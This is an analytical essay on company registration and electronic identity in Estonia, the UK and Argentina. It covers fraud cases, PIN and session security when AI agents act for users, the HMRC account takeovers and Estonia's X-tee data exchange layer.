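Estonia began to license companies that exchange or hold cryptocurrency in late 2017, earlier than most of the EU. Its officials later said that the first rules demanded little of applicants, gave the authorities little time to check them, and let in many firms that were Estonian only on paper. Bloomberg's *Clients of Estonia’s E-Residency Project Linked to Crypto Scams* counted 1,234 licensed companies at the end of 2019. The Estonian FIU (2024) cites unofficial estimates that nearly 55% of the world's crypto service providers were once in Estonia, a country of 1.3 million people. When around 600 of them remained, the unit had some negative information related to money laundering on about 95% of the firms or people connected with them. This isn't a conviction rate, since a single piece of information was enough to count, but it still points to widespread problems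 in the sector.

About a third of the licensed crypto companies had at least one e-resident among their people in 2020, Bloomberg reported from an FIU study. In all, 554 current or former e-residents were involved, equal to under 1% of the roughly 70,000 cards issued by then. The FIU also connected e-residents with a few large exit scams, in which a firm takes customers' deposits and then stops paying out, though the companies concerned had registered in other countries. Ott Vatter answered that the study found e-residents among the fraudsters, not that all the fraudsters were e-residents. The figures support his point, since two thirds of the crypto companies had no e-residents. The weak licence was therefore probably the main attraction and the card a convenience.

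Estonia also tightened its licensing rules for crypto firms. A 2020 amendment required them to have their place of business and management in Estonia, and the FIU revoked 1,808 licences that year. A firm could have more than one licence, because the law treated exchanges and wallets as separate services. By August, 353 licensed companies were left. A second amendment in March 2022 raised the capital requirement sharply and set standards for managers, IT systems and internal audits. The Estonian Ministry of Finance counted 42 licensed providers at the end of 2024.

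This is the clearest success in the Estonian record, but it had two side effects. First, many firms that lost their licences moved to Lithuania, where the number of licensed crypto providers rose from 8 in 2020 to 850 at the end of 2022. Several Estonian service providers advertised the Lithuanian licence on their websites. Second, the money did not leave with the firms, and the remaining providers had a turnover of about €32 billion in 2024, the highest in the five years. Much of the risk is in a few providers that serve online casinos. Even so, the risk assessment rates the sector's remaining risk as medium and lower than before.

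### Which of Estonia's repairs worked

The local contact person accepts official letters for a company whose board is abroad. The contact is usually a licensed company service provider, which the state expects to know its clients and report suspicious ones. There is little evidence that these firms do so. FIU inspectors visited 20 of them between 2020 and 2024 and found failings at 16. The firms submitted 9 reports in 2020 and 46 in 2024. None of those that had set up companies for the risky crypto firms or gambling schemes in the assessment had reported them. By one estimate, about 40% of providers work without a licence.

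The contact person gives the state somewhere to send a letter, which helps when an honest owner forgets a deadline but not much when the owner has abandoned the company. A sector-wide inspection in 2022 led about 30 firms to give up their licences, and the FIU revoked 13 more.

After the money-laundering scandals in the Baltic banking sector, banks imposed tougher checks of their own, closing e-residents' accounts or refusing to open them where the business had too little to do with Estonia. Of Estonian credit institutions, 43% still vet e-residents more strictly than other customers. The Baltic Times' *Money laundering risk profiles differ in the Baltic states* (2026) reports that the banks' exposure to high-risk non-residents has fallen significantly. The refusals protect the banks but do less to stop misuse of the companies, because an Estonian company can hold its accounts with a payment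 firm in another country, as in the typical scheme described by the FIU. The refusals also leave honest e-residents without access to ordinary banking.

Since August 2025, a company that wants an Estonian VAT number has had to prove an economic connection with Estonia. The rule is well aimed, because the big frauds needed VAT numbers and e-residents' companies misuse them more often than anything else. Marta's company would pass easily because all its clients are in Estonia, while a shell that trades between accounts in two other countries should fail. The statistics in the risk assessment stop at the end of 2024, before the rule existed, so they can't show whether such shells fail in practice.

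In 2024 the register also began deleting companies that had failed to file annual reports. Of the companies that e-residents were part of in spring 2023, 23% were gone a year and a half later, compared with 12% of all companies. Deleting a shell company prevents anyone from selling it on, though by then a fraudster has often finished using it.

The repairs that had results changed whether a company could hold a crypto licence or an Estonian bank account after it was formed. Over the same years, the register made forming a company easier. This division seems sensible, and it suits agents too, because it doesn't matter who or what filled in the form if the dangerous permissions come later and require evidence.

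### Companies House

The United Kingdom began with even weaker controls. For decades Companies House, the British registrar, accepted nearly any correctly completed form. Incorporating a company online cost £12 until 2024, and the registrar could not require directors to prove that they existed.

Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, the registrar can now question filings, reject them, and remove false information. Since 18 November 2025, new directors and the people who control a company have had to verify their identity. Existing directors had a one-year transition period. People can verify online, where software compares their face with an identity document, or through an authorised corporate service provider, which is a firm registered with Companies House and supervised for compliance with money laundering rules. The Act also provides that businesses filing for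 other companies must have this status.

Verification should remove invented directors and make it harder to register someone as a director without their knowledge. Estonia's record suggests it will not stop real people from lending their names or forming companies for sale. All 13 e-residents in the electronics fraud had been through an identity check and a police background check, which Britain does not require.

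The rules for filing agents also leave a gap for software. A firm that files for clients has to answer to a supervisor, but an AI agent that a director runs on a laptop is not a firm and would use the company's own login. Filing for a company requires the company number, which is public, and an authentication code (Marjoribanks, 2026, *Companies House issues security statement regarding WebFiling security issue*). Like an Estonian login, the code does not show whether its user is a person.

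In March 2026 even that check failed. On 12 March, John Hewitt, who works for the business address provider Ghost Mail, was logged in to WebFiling, the online filing service. Hewitt pressed the browser's Back button a few times and accidentally got past the authentication step into the dashboard of another director's company, according to ICAEW's *Companies House data glitch* (2026). Companies House identified the problem the next day, suspended the service over the weekend, and wrote to every registered company, according to its *Email to registered companies about the WebFiling security issue* (2026).

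Any logged-in user could have seen and changed directors' home addresses and dates of birth, or a company's email address, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Users may also have been able to file accounts or replace a director at somebody else's company. Companies House had introduced the fault in an October 2025 update, and it lasted about five months. The update was part of the reforms under the 2023 Act, which were meant to keep false information off the register.

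Identity verification could not have helped, because Hewitt was a legitimate user with a legitimate login. The system failed later, when it did not check whether he was authorized to act for the company. Hewitt reached the flaw by pressing Back a few times, and he reported it. An agent that gets lost on a website may try dozens of paths in a minute and could file on the wrong company's record without noticing. A service that agents will use has to check authority again at every submission and can't rely on users following the intended route.

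### What a thousand companies would cost

Somebody could tell an agent to form 1,000 companies in Estonia and 1,000 in the UK, with either one founder for all of them or a different founder for each. In Estonia, each company costs €265, each e-Residency card €150 and each contact person €200 to €400 a year. In the UK, Companies House raised its online incorporation fee from £50 to £100 in February 2026, and directors can verify their identity online for free.

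| | Estonia | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| State fees for 1,000 companies | €265,000 | £100,000 |
| Contact persons, first year | €200,000–400,000 | not required |
| Identity check, one founder | €150 | free |
| Identity checks, 1,000 founders | €150,000 | free |
| Total with one founder | €465,150–665,150 | £100,000 |
| Total with 1,000 founders | €615,000–815,000 | £100,000 |

The British total excludes the cost of a registered office, which has to be in the UK, and any bulk discount would lower the Estonian total. Even so, the Estonian total is several times as large. At the old British fee of £12, the same thousand companies would have cost £12,000.

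Software can now easily fill in the forms for 1,000 companies. In Estonia, a single founder would still have to sign 1,000 times with a PIN, which would take nearly 17 hours at a minute each, unless the founder gave the software the PIN too. But one person with 1,000 new companies is easy to spot in either country's register, so a careful fraudster would want many founders. Using many founders is much slower in Estonia, because each needs a police check and a trip to collect a card. In Britain, each founder needs a real face and a real document but doesn't have to travel. This difference will shrink if Estonia replaces the visit with a phone app.

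The contact persons should also slow mass registrations, since a firm that receives 1,000 similar clients in a week ought to ask questions, but the inspection results suggest that this check is unreliable. The proof of economic connection required for a VAT number is harder for people to mass-produce than an application form, but an agent can write a thousand plausible contracts and business plans as readily as a thousand forms. The tax board would do better to rely on evidence from someone other than the applicant, such as a customer's VAT return showing the purchase.

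Fees discourage people who want companies in bulk, for instance to resell them or to fill a register with junk, but they don't deter serious fraud. At today's prices, the 11 Estonian companies and 13 cards in the electronics case would cost less than €10,000, including contact persons, while the estimated tax loss was €297 million.

### Argentina's "non-human corporation"

Estonia and Britain both assume that there is a human behind each company. Argentina's government has proposed to loosen that assumption. President Javier Milei set out the idea in a *Financial Times* article on 4 June 2026, to which the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, contributed. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* describes the proposal's centrepiece as a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots, in which human shareholders are optional. The bill would replace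 the company law in force since 1972. El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* explains that the current law does not allow a company without people, because its members must be humans or legal persons that humans represent.

The text of the bill is more cautious than the article. It introduces a label for automated companies, which do business through algorithms or AI agents and need no employees. These companies must put the word "Automated" in their name, according to the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The bill separately introduces a new legal form based on the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), in which members hold digital tokens and a program on a blockchain (a shared, tamper-resistant ledger) carries out decisions.

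Even the DAO form in Argentina's bill requires people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, points to a human legal representative for acts that need a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. The bill also requires human administrators, whose appointment goes on the public register, and a mechanism that lets only identified members acquire tokens. It gives legal personality to the company, as company law always has, but not to the AI.

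The promoter's liability ends once the company is properly registered. After that, the company's own assets have to cover its debts and any damage its program does. An administrator is liable for deliberate harm, abuse of powers or breaking the law, but not for an honest failure to foresee what the software would do.

The government sent the bill to Congress at the end of May 2026, and the Senate was debating it by 24 June (Perfil, *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos*, 2026). It was still a bill in late September. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned against it in a public dispute with Milei (Gestión, *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica*, 2026). Experts told the news agency EFE that it was a leap into the void that would make the country a laboratory of artificial impunity (ABC Color, *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio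 de impunidad artificial"*, 2026). Civil society groups object in a joint statement that the reform obscures who really owns a company (FARN, *El Senado de remate*, 2026). The senate of the province of Corrientes, in its *Resolución Nº 14*, asks the province's national senators to protect provincial powers that several of the bill's articles might reduce.

The worry about impunity is reasonable, but the problem already exists without AI. An Estonian company with one cent of capital and a straw man on its board leaves its victims with nobody to sue. Automation could produce more such companies, faster, because a human straw man has to be found, paid and kept quiet, while a company that needs only one representative on paper can share that person with hundreds of others. Whether Argentina's bill limits how many companies one representative may serve therefore matters more than whether the shareholders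 are human.

The objection about ownership is the stronger one. Estonia has trouble with beneficial owners because its register accepts any name, and if human shareholders were optional, a false or empty entry would be harder to recognise as false. A competing bill in Argentina's lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would also allow automated companies and provide for registration within 24 hours. But it includes rules on identifying the real owners, and its title refers to human responsibility.

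## Control of the key: logins, signatures and account takeover

To register a thousand Estonian companies, a founder would have to type a PIN a thousand times or give it to a program. Estonian systems cannot detect whether the cardholder or a program entered the PIN, so they rely on the cardholder to keep the key from everyone else. Fraudsters have exploited this for years, and it also lets an agent use a login meant for one person.

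### From PIN to session

An e-resident's card has two certificates, each with its own private key and PIN. e-Residency explains that PIN1 identifies the holder and PIN2 gives their signature. A login only identifies the holder to a website, while a signature commits them to a particular text, so it matters which PIN a service asks for.

Holders can also log in and sign with a phone. The comparison below draws on ID.ee's official guide *Smart-ID* and the Estonian Tax and Customs Board's advice to foreigners.

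| | ID-card or e-resident's card | Mobile-ID | Smart-ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the private key is | In the card's chip | In the phone's SIM card | Split between an app and the provider's server |
| How people get it | From the police, after an identity check | SIM from a phone operator, certificates from the police | They install the app, then confirm who they are with an ID-card, Mobile-ID or a visit to a bank |
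| Where they type the PIN | On the computer or the card reader | On the phone | On the phone |
| How long it lasts | Up to five years | Up to five years | Three years |

Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) runs a shared login page for government bodies, as its *Authentication services* describes. Suppose Marta uses the page to log in to the tax board from her computer with Smart-ID.

1. The tax board's website sends her browser to the shared login page, where she chooses Smart-ID.
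2. The page displays a QR code that keeps changing. Marta scans it with the app and types PIN1, and the app and the provider's server together sign the login request.
3. The login service checks the signature and sends the tax board an identity token, a signed message about who has logged in.
4. The tax board checks the token and opens a session. From then on, the browser identifies itself with a temporary code that the website gave it, and Marta's key plays no part.
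5. If a service needs a signature, it sends a new request. Marta types PIN2, and the key signs the hash of that particular document or payment.

The login token contains little information. A sample in *ID cards*, documentation from eID Easy, a company that connects websites to digital identities, lists the personal code, name, date of birth, country and login method. Estonia's eeID login service adds the assurance level when that is available. None of these fields shows whether a person or a program is operating the browser, and because they describe only the moment of login, they would not show if someone else took over the keyboard a minute later.

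A session may also give access to services beyond the website where it began. RIA has built a single sign-on system, which adds session management to the shared login according to its *Technical specification* (2024). In an early RIA design, a visitor who already had a session of a sufficient assurance level could enter another service without logging in again. This is convenient for people, but if Marta opens a session so that an agent can file one VAT return, the agent may also be able to enter other government services that use the same system.

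### What "sole control" requires

Article 26 of the eIDAS regulation, the EU's 2014 law on electronic identification, requires, among other things, that a qualified signature be made with signing data that the signatory "can, with a high level of confidence, use under his sole control". The signing data is the private key. The regulation defines a signatory as a natural person, so an agent cannot be one.

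Suppose Marta leaves her card in the reader and gives her agent PIN2 so it can sign the company's annual report while she sleeps. It is not obvious whether she still has sole control of her signing key.

A lawyer defending the signature could argue from the word "can" that the condition concerns the signing tool, which must allow its holder to keep others out, as Marta's card does. Sole control also does not require physical possession of the key, since the regulation lets a provider look after keys for their owners, and Smart-ID keeps part of each key on a server. An agent that follows Marta's orders might count as her tool, like the signing program she already uses. The best argument is probably the practical one. If sharing a PIN cancelled the signature, anyone who regretted a contract could escape it by proving that they had given the PIN away, even though the other party could not have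 known.

The argument against letting an agent sign with a person's key is that the signer must have "sole" control of it. Marta's signing program requires her PIN for each signature, but an agent that knows the PIN can sign a text she has never read. The rule for companies supports this stricter reading. A company cannot sign, but it can apply an electronic seal, which shows that a document came from it, and seals suit automated systems. Article 36 requires the company to have the sealing data under its control but omits the word "sole", so lawmakers seem to have intended a stricter standard for people who sign.

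The stricter reading looks closer to the text, but Marta could not necessarily disown the annual report. She chose to hand over the PIN, and a court would have good reason to hold her to what her agent signed. Validation software can't settle the matter, because it would report her signature as valid either way. SK ID Solutions' *Terms and Conditions for Use of Certificates for ID-1 Format Identity Documents* (2024), the rules for earlier Estonian cards, define a private key as one "assumed to be kept in secret by the holder". Every service that accepts a signature makes the same assumption.

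The current contract is much clearer than the law. Zetes Estonia (2025), the private company that creates the certificates on Estonian cards, forbids holders from giving up control over them "to another person or to an automated system" and bans automated signing. These terms took effect on 20 October 2025 and cover e-residents' cards. An older summary on ID.ee warned people not to give their card or PINs to "anybody else", which left some room to argue that the warning did not cover programs.

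Under the Zetes terms, holders must also report any loss of control of the card, including a PIN that is no longer secret, and ask for revocation. On a strict reading, Marta would have to do this as soon as her agent learned the PIN. Revoking the certificates also ends an e-resident's card, so she would then have to apply for a new one. Hardly anyone will report a shared PIN, and Zetes cannot see who types it. The ban may matter mainly after something goes wrong, because Zetes rejects liability for losses where someone used a certificate improperly.

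In Amorelli's method, the owner scans the code and the agent takes over the open session. This would probably fall outside the ban even if the owner logged in with a card, because the agent never handles the key. The terms therefore prohibit the riskier practice but not the more common-sense one.

### Scam calls in Estonia

People in Estonia lost €29 million to fraudsters in 2025, about three times as much as the year before, according to RIA's *A surge in scams costs Estonian people 29 million euros*. RIA blames the rise on callers who now speak fluent Estonian, when poor Estonian used to give them away. ERR News' *Scammers getting increasingly sophisticated, €23 million taken in 2025 so far* (2025) reported that victims lost €900,000 on a single day in November.

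The Estonian Banking Association's *Prevention of fraud* reports 3,685 victims and nearly €31 million in losses, but that total includes fake investments and bogus sales as well as account takeover. The close to €11.5 million lost to scam calls is a better guide to what criminals gain by manipulating logins, although some of these victims probably made the transfers themselves.

In one case, a fraudster phoned a non-profit organisation that was expecting an electrician at a building site. The caller posed as the electrician, arranged a visit and asked the victim to "confirm" it with Smart-ID, and the victim entered PIN1. Then a supposed police officer and a supposed bank employee rang to say that someone had broken into the organisation's account. They asked the victim to reverse the transactions by entering PIN1 and PIN2 several times. Those entries instead authorised the fraudsters' own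 transfers, which totalled more than €120,000.

Hekotek, a machinery manufacturer, lost more. Callers who claimed to work for the Health Insurance Fund got enough information from its chief financial officer to open a new Smart-ID account in the officer's name. Others, posing as police and bank staff, then gained access to the officer's computer through AnyDesk, a remote-control program. The fraudsters opened the banking application and used the new Smart-ID account to approve 52 transfers worth €1.6 million in two hours. Hekotek has recovered only part of the money, and the company and its former finance chief are now in court over who should bear the loss of more than €1 million.

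Arnis Paršovs, a security researcher at the University of Tartu, thinks the designers deserve more of the blame than the victims. In *Banks fail to implement measures against Smart-ID phishing*, he says large-scale phishing began in 2019, after banks replaced printed password cards with Smart-ID. Before that, callers had to ask for a password, which made people suspicious. With Smart-ID, the caller only needs the victim to confirm a request, which is how people are supposed to use the system. Paršovs adds that decades of research have found that ordinary users are little better than chance at recognising phishing websites. The banks would partly agree, since LHV (2026) says that most modern scams don't exploit technological weaknesses.

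State services adopted Smart-ID+ on 26 February 2026 to fix a weakness in how logins start. Under the old procedure, a scammer anywhere who knew a person's code could enter it on a login page and make a request appear on that person's phone. Now the user must scan a changing QR code or open the app from the phone they are using to log in, as RIA's *Smart-ID+ introduced on 26 February for more secure login to state e-services* (2026) explains. Bigbank and LHV followed in June, while Swedbank and SEB planned to switch later in the year. In ERR News' *Banks taking on scammers with new Smart-ID+ upgrade*, Liisa Luukin, a board member of the company behind Smart-ID, said the old phone-call attacks were "now over".

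That is plausible for the call that triggers a login remotely. The repair would not have saved Hekotek, because the fraudsters had a working Smart-ID account of their own and could have scanned any code themselves. Amorelli's tool shows its user a login code to scan, and a malicious program posing as a bookkeeping assistant could get around the repair by doing the same.

### The fraud on British tax accounts

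His Majesty's Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, suffered a much larger takeover. In 2024 criminals began claiming tax repayments in the names of people whose employers deduct their income tax, under a system called Pay As You Earn. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, wrote that they had collected personal details from phishing, from data breaches at other organisations and from the dark web. His letter appears in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HM Revenue and Customs on security and customer service* (2025).

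The criminals used these details to enter existing online tax accounts or open new ones. In many cases the taxpayer had no active account, according to evidence to Parliament reported by ICAEW (2025), the accountants' professional body. People whose employers handle their tax have little reason to open an account, so the criminals were often the first to log in.

HMRC locked about 100,000 accounts, or 0.22% of its customers, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Chair from the First Permanent Secretary* (2025). HMRC first put the loss at £47 million and then at £49 million. The later figure averages about £490 per locked account, roughly the size of an ordinary refund, though the criminals may not have collected money from every account. The taxpayers lost nothing, because the state had paid out the refunds.

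HMRC knew about the fraud by December 2024 but took months to clean up the accounts. Angela MacDonald, its deputy chief executive, told MPs that staff had to be sure they were talking to the real customer, not the criminal. The Treasury Committee learned of the fraud only on 4 June 2025, from an announcement published while HMRC's leaders were giving evidence to it. MacDonald insisted that this was not a cyber-attack, since nobody had hacked HMRC or extracted its data. The chair, Meg Hillier, replied that the average person would call it an attack (Treasury Committee, *Work of HM Revenue and Customs*, 2025).

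MacDonald's distinction is correct but a weak defence, because the criminals got in by satisfying HMRC's own checks. Neither this fraud nor the Estonian ones needed a weakness in the encryption, such as the flaw researchers found in Estonian card chips in 2017. In Hekotek's case and in Britain, the criminals obtained a new credential in somebody else's name. Stronger keys would have made little difference, because the criminals would have received those instead.

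HMRC is setting up a Fraud Prevention Centre, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on HMRC Annual Report and Accounts 2026* (2026). But in April 2026 a minister told Parliament that HMRC could not say how many accounts criminals had entered in each of the previous three years, because different teams record these cases in different systems (Parallel Parliament, *Revenue and Customs*, 2026). If a tax authority cannot count the accounts criminals have entered, it will also struggle to count those entered by authorised AI agents.

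### What the state sees when an agent uses a login

An agent that uses its owner's login looks to the service much like an account takeover, although the owner has consented. How much the state can see and limit what the agent does depends on how the owner gives it access.

| Arrangement | What the state sees | What the state can limit | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner logs in and the agent takes over the session | A login by the owner | The length of the session, and which acts need a new signature | Anything the service allows without PIN2, until the session ends |
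| The agent holds the card and PINs, or a stored password | Logins and signatures by the owner | Very little that would not restrict the owner too | Anything the owner could do or sign, at any hour |
| The agent prepares the act and the owner signs it | The owner's signature on a particular text | What the owner must see before signing | Whatever the owner fails to notice |

Taking over a session gives Marta's agent far more access than it needs. The tax board's online service also lets a user submit customs declarations, read past payments and official letters, and reschedule tax debts, and the agent could do all of this by mistake within half an hour.

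Stored credentials are worse, but to different degrees. Anyone who copies a file containing a password can use the password from another computer, and Marta might never know. Nobody can copy the key out of her card, but a program that knows the PIN can use the card for as long as it is in the reader. It could even use the card to open a Smart-ID account on another device, as cardholders can do according to the guide on ID.ee. Marta would then have a credential she did not know about, which is how Hekotek lost its money.

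The tax board could try to detect agents by their behaviour, for example by flagging a return filed four seconds after login. This would also flag a human accountant who uploads a prepared file, and an agent could avoid the check by waiting before it files.

When the agent prepares the return and Marta signs it, the state has the best evidence that she approved it, because her key signed the actual figures. But that evidence is weaker if she didn't check them carefully.

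### When a person should approve

Once Marta has told an agent to read her books and draft returns, it does not need to ask her again each month. Filing a €960 return is also fairly safe if the company owes about that much every month, because the money goes to the state and the company can correct a mistake later. Approval matters more when money goes to a new recipient. The British criminals were after refunds, so approval also matters more when a return turns a payment into a refund or when someone changes the account that receives refunds.

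Appointing a board member or selling the company should also need a signature, because these acts are hard to undo. Any step that creates another credential should need one too, even if it looks like routine administration. At Hekotek, opening a Smart-ID account let the fraudsters approve everything that followed.

Research on security warnings suggests that asking people to approve every step an agent takes would backfire, because they would pay less attention to each request. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan, Jenkins and colleagues (2015) showed people the same warnings repeatedly in a brain scanner. Activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply at the second showing and kept falling. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention longer.

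Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, studied more than 25 million warnings in real browsers. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of the warnings about a website's encryption certificate, and Firefox users about 33%. The warnings differed in design, but Akhawe and Felt also suggested that Chrome users might have tired of them, because Firefox remembered users' exceptions and so showed warnings less often.

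*Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the program Amorelli used, approved 93% of its requests for permission. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so this does not prove carelessness, but it does mean that a dangerous request would arrive in the middle of a long run of approvals.

An agent that asked Marta for approval at each of the seven steps from opening her books to paying the tax would interrupt her 84 times a year. If it asked only for a signature on the finished return, it would interrupt her 12 times, and she might actually read the figures. The tax board could reduce the interruptions further by asking only about returns that differ from her usual pattern, but it would then miss small errors that repeat every month.

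The receiving system should also send the figures it has received to Marta's phone, because an agent that controls her screen can display €960 while it submits €9,600, through a fault or tampering. A card reader with its own keypad sends the PIN directly to the chip so that malicious software cannot read it, as a course at the University of Tartu teaches, but Marta still relies on the computer to show her what she is signing. In Smart-ID, the services already initiate the signature requests, according to SK ID Solutions (2024), so they could send these figures. The request should name the company, the tax period and the amount, since a prompt with only the tax board's name would look the same for both sums.

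RIA recommends that companies have two employees confirm every invoice, which would help if a caller deceived one of them. Marta's company has no second person, so a limit that works when she isn't paying attention may protect her more than another prompt. Paršovs points out that the old password cards had a daily cap of a few hundred euros, and that banks set no comparable limit for Smart-ID. A cap that small would be too low for a manufacturer, but Hekotek's 52 fraudulent transfers averaged about €31,000, and a bank that paused after the fifth would have stopped most of the loss, even if the fraudsters could keep entering PINs.

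## The data exchange layer: which system may request which record

After Marta's agent submits the VAT return, the tax board's computers may query the business register to check whether she still sits on the company's board. This request doesn't use her card, PIN or phone. The register responds because the request comes from the tax board, and the data exchange layer lets it verify the sender.

The business register was one of the first two databases that Estonia connected to this layer, X-tee. Each authority keeps the records it needs for its own work and requests the rest from others, so no single database holds everything the state knows about a person.

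### One request from start to end

Each member organisation connects to X-tee through a security server, a computer that sits between the member's own systems and the internet and manages keys, certificates and encryption. A member can register several subsystems, each with its own permissions. RIA, which runs the layer, keeps a central list of members and trusted certificate issuers, and every security server regularly downloads a signed copy. Records travel directly between members' security servers.

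The software's technical documentation, X-Road (2015), divides an exchange into more than 40 steps. Simplified, the question about Marta's board seat goes like this.

1. The tax board's information system writes a request that names the service it wants from the business register, and passes it to the tax board's security server.
2. That server checks that the system is one of its registered clients. Depending on the settings, it also compares the system's certificate with a stored copy.
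3. It finds the address of the register's security server, and the two open an encrypted connection in which each presents a certificate.
4. The tax board's server signs the request with the tax board's key. It sends the request along with recent proof from the certificate issuer that its own certificate is still valid.
5. The register's server checks that the service exists, is switched on and is open to the subsystem that is asking. Then it verifies the signature and passes the request on.
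6. The register's system looks up the record. Its server adds a hash of the original request to the reply, signs the reply and returns it.
7. The tax board's server verifies the signature and compares the hash with the request it sent, so nobody can pass off the answer to a different question. Then it hands over the reply.

Both servers also store the signed messages. If a check fails, the tax board gets an error message and no record.

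The settings for step 2 let an administrator choose a plain connection between the information system and the security server, in which case the server skips the certificate comparison. It then relies on the organisation's internal network to keep other programs away, so any program that can reach the server there could send requests in the organisation's name. An official who gives an AI agent access to that network should know which setting is in use.

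### What the layer checks and what it leaves to members

The owner of the data controls the access list in step 5, and nobody has access by default. Publishing a service does not open it to other members, according to X-Road's security specification (2019). The owner grants access to a subsystem or a group, as the Nordic Institute's *How Service Access Rights Are Managed?* explains, and not to individual people. Members can send only the kinds of request that the owner has prepared in advance, so the tax board can't search another authority's register freely.

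The data exchange layer verifies organisations, and each organisation verifies its own users. The architecture document, X-Road (2015), calls this two-level authentication. The requesting organisation has to log in its users, decide what each of them may do, and include the user's identity in the request. When the tax board queries the business register, the register therefore gets the user's identity from the tax board, not from the user. A data owner that wants stronger proof of identity can require everyone who makes a query to identify themselves, for instance with an ID card.

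None of these checks covers the reason for a request. An official examining Marta's return, a nightly program and an official curious about an ex-husband could all send the same query from the same subsystem. That is tolerable as long as the member can control its staff and can be held legally responsible for them.

### How much of the traffic comes from machines

In July 2026 X-tee carried 374.9 million queries between 1,000 organisations, 251 of them government bodies, according to the RIA factsheet quoted in the National Capability Benchmark's *X-Road national data exchange layer*. That is nearly triple the 133 million it carried in July 2020.

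The software company Nortal gets a higher count from the public logs: 3.87 billion requests in the 182 days from December 2025 to May 2026, or about 21 million a day and 650 million a month. July is a quiet month, but in 2020 it had only about a fifth fewer requests than December, based on the December figure in Viira (2021), *Audit „X-tee haldus ja töökindlus“*, so Nortal and RIA are probably counting differently.

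Ilves writes that the overwhelming majority of queries are already machine-to-machine, but gives no percentage. The public logs can't be used to calculate one. Nortal's *Methodology & limits* explains that they only count requests for each organisation and service, so they don't show whether a person's click set off a request. The claim is still plausible. Nortal notes, for example, that licensed gambling operators must check a state list of people with a gambling restriction before each login or game. Employees could not type in all those names by hand.

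Nortal's *Facts & Figures* reports that 67.1% of requests go from one government body to another, and that the state supplies the data in about 90% of all calls. Companies make up 723 of the 1,083 members that Nortal observed but send only 12.9% of the requests, and many of these companies are public hospitals. Private businesses account for about 4.6%.

Estonian registers have handled requests from software for years, so a request from an agent would not be new in that respect. But nearly all of this software belongs to public bodies that depend on the data exchange layer for their daily work and have strong reason to follow its rules.

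### What the auditors found in 2021

Even so, Estonia's National Audit Office found that RIA and the members had been careless about those rules. Its February 2021 report, *Administration and reliability of X-Road*, examined whether RIA had dealt with the main risks to the system and whether RIA and the members followed the government's requirements.

Between April 2017 and April 2020, the central services did well, with one serious interruption. The weaknesses were in the arrangements between members. Riigikontroll's *X-tee haldus ja töökindlus* (2021), the full report in Estonian, states that RIA could find joining papers for about 83% of a random sample of a tenth of all members.

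Members must also sign an agreement with each other before one uses the other's data. A quarter of the organisations that answered the auditors' survey did not always do so. Some opened a service after an e-mail request, and the city of Tallinn signed no agreements because it offered few services and thought the agreements unnecessary. Only 38% of respondents had agreements with private bodies.

The regulation required data owners to make sure that a private company had adequate security before giving it access. None of the audited state authorities did. They accepted the company's own assurance, although some had already had problems with private members, such as requests for too much data at once.

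RIA's data exchange department believed that the supervision department verified what new members declared when they joined, but the supervision department told the auditors that it did not.

The auditors recommended more precise security requirements, a system for inspecting private members, signed documents from every member, and regular recovery tests. RIA agreed with much of this and promised the tests. It preferred to put the details in the subscription contract that members sign rather than in a government regulation, and had approved a new version of the contract in August 2020. The general terms that RIA attaches to this contract bind members to both the contract and the 2016 regulation.

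Inspecting private members proved harder. RIA admitted that it had concentrated on public bodies and would first have to assess whether its powers were sufficient. The interior ministry's IT centre replied that it had no legal basis for checking privately run systems. Data owners thus had a duty to make sure a company was secure but no right to inspect it.

### The theft of 286,438 photographs

Five months later somebody did obtain a large amount of personal data, but the fault was in a service RIA managed itself. The service let people download their own photo from the state's identity documents database. RIA's *The Police and Border Guard Board and the Information System Authority stopped* (2021) reports that a man in Estonia used it to download the photos of 286,438 people.

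The man had people's names and personal codes, which are available from public sources such as the commercial register. He used these to forge digital certificates, and the service treated each query as if the person in the photo had sent it. Five subsystems were supposed to check each photo request, but one of RIA's applications "did not sufficiently check the validity of the query". The flaw was several years old. According to RIA, the suspect never got into the database and obtained everything through individual queries. The database presumably worked as intended, returning photos to a state service that was authorized to request them.

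An outside company, SK ID Solutions, noticed the unusually high number of queries first and told RIA on 16 July. RIA found the mass download on 21 July and closed the service, and the next day it gave the police a possible IP address. On 23 July the police arrested the suspect and RIA reopened the repaired service. RIA then spent several days checking its other services for the same weakness and reported finding none. In a follow-up statement, RIA (2021) apologised for the flaw and for not detecting it earlier.

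RIA played down the harm, mostly with reason. A photo, a name and a personal code do not give access to any state service or bank account. The police found no sign that the suspect had passed the photos on. Because Estonia keeps its records in separate databases, he got no other document data. But RIA conceded that someone could use a stolen photo, name and code to make a crude fake document and rent a car or a bicycle abroad.

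A limit on how much one person may request would not have helped, because the thief posed as 286,438 different people, each of whom appeared to want one photo. The total number of requests gave him away, but RIA did not close the service until five days after the first warning. A limit on how many people can log in from one address might have stopped him sooner, at least until he spread the queries over several addresses.

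### Airtel and the Aadhaar check

The Estonian suspect had no right to use the service as he did. In India, a company with a valid licence for a government interface misused it on a larger scale. Licensed companies there can verify customers who have an Aadhaar, the national identity number, against the database of the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI). This process is called eKYC, for "electronic know your customer".

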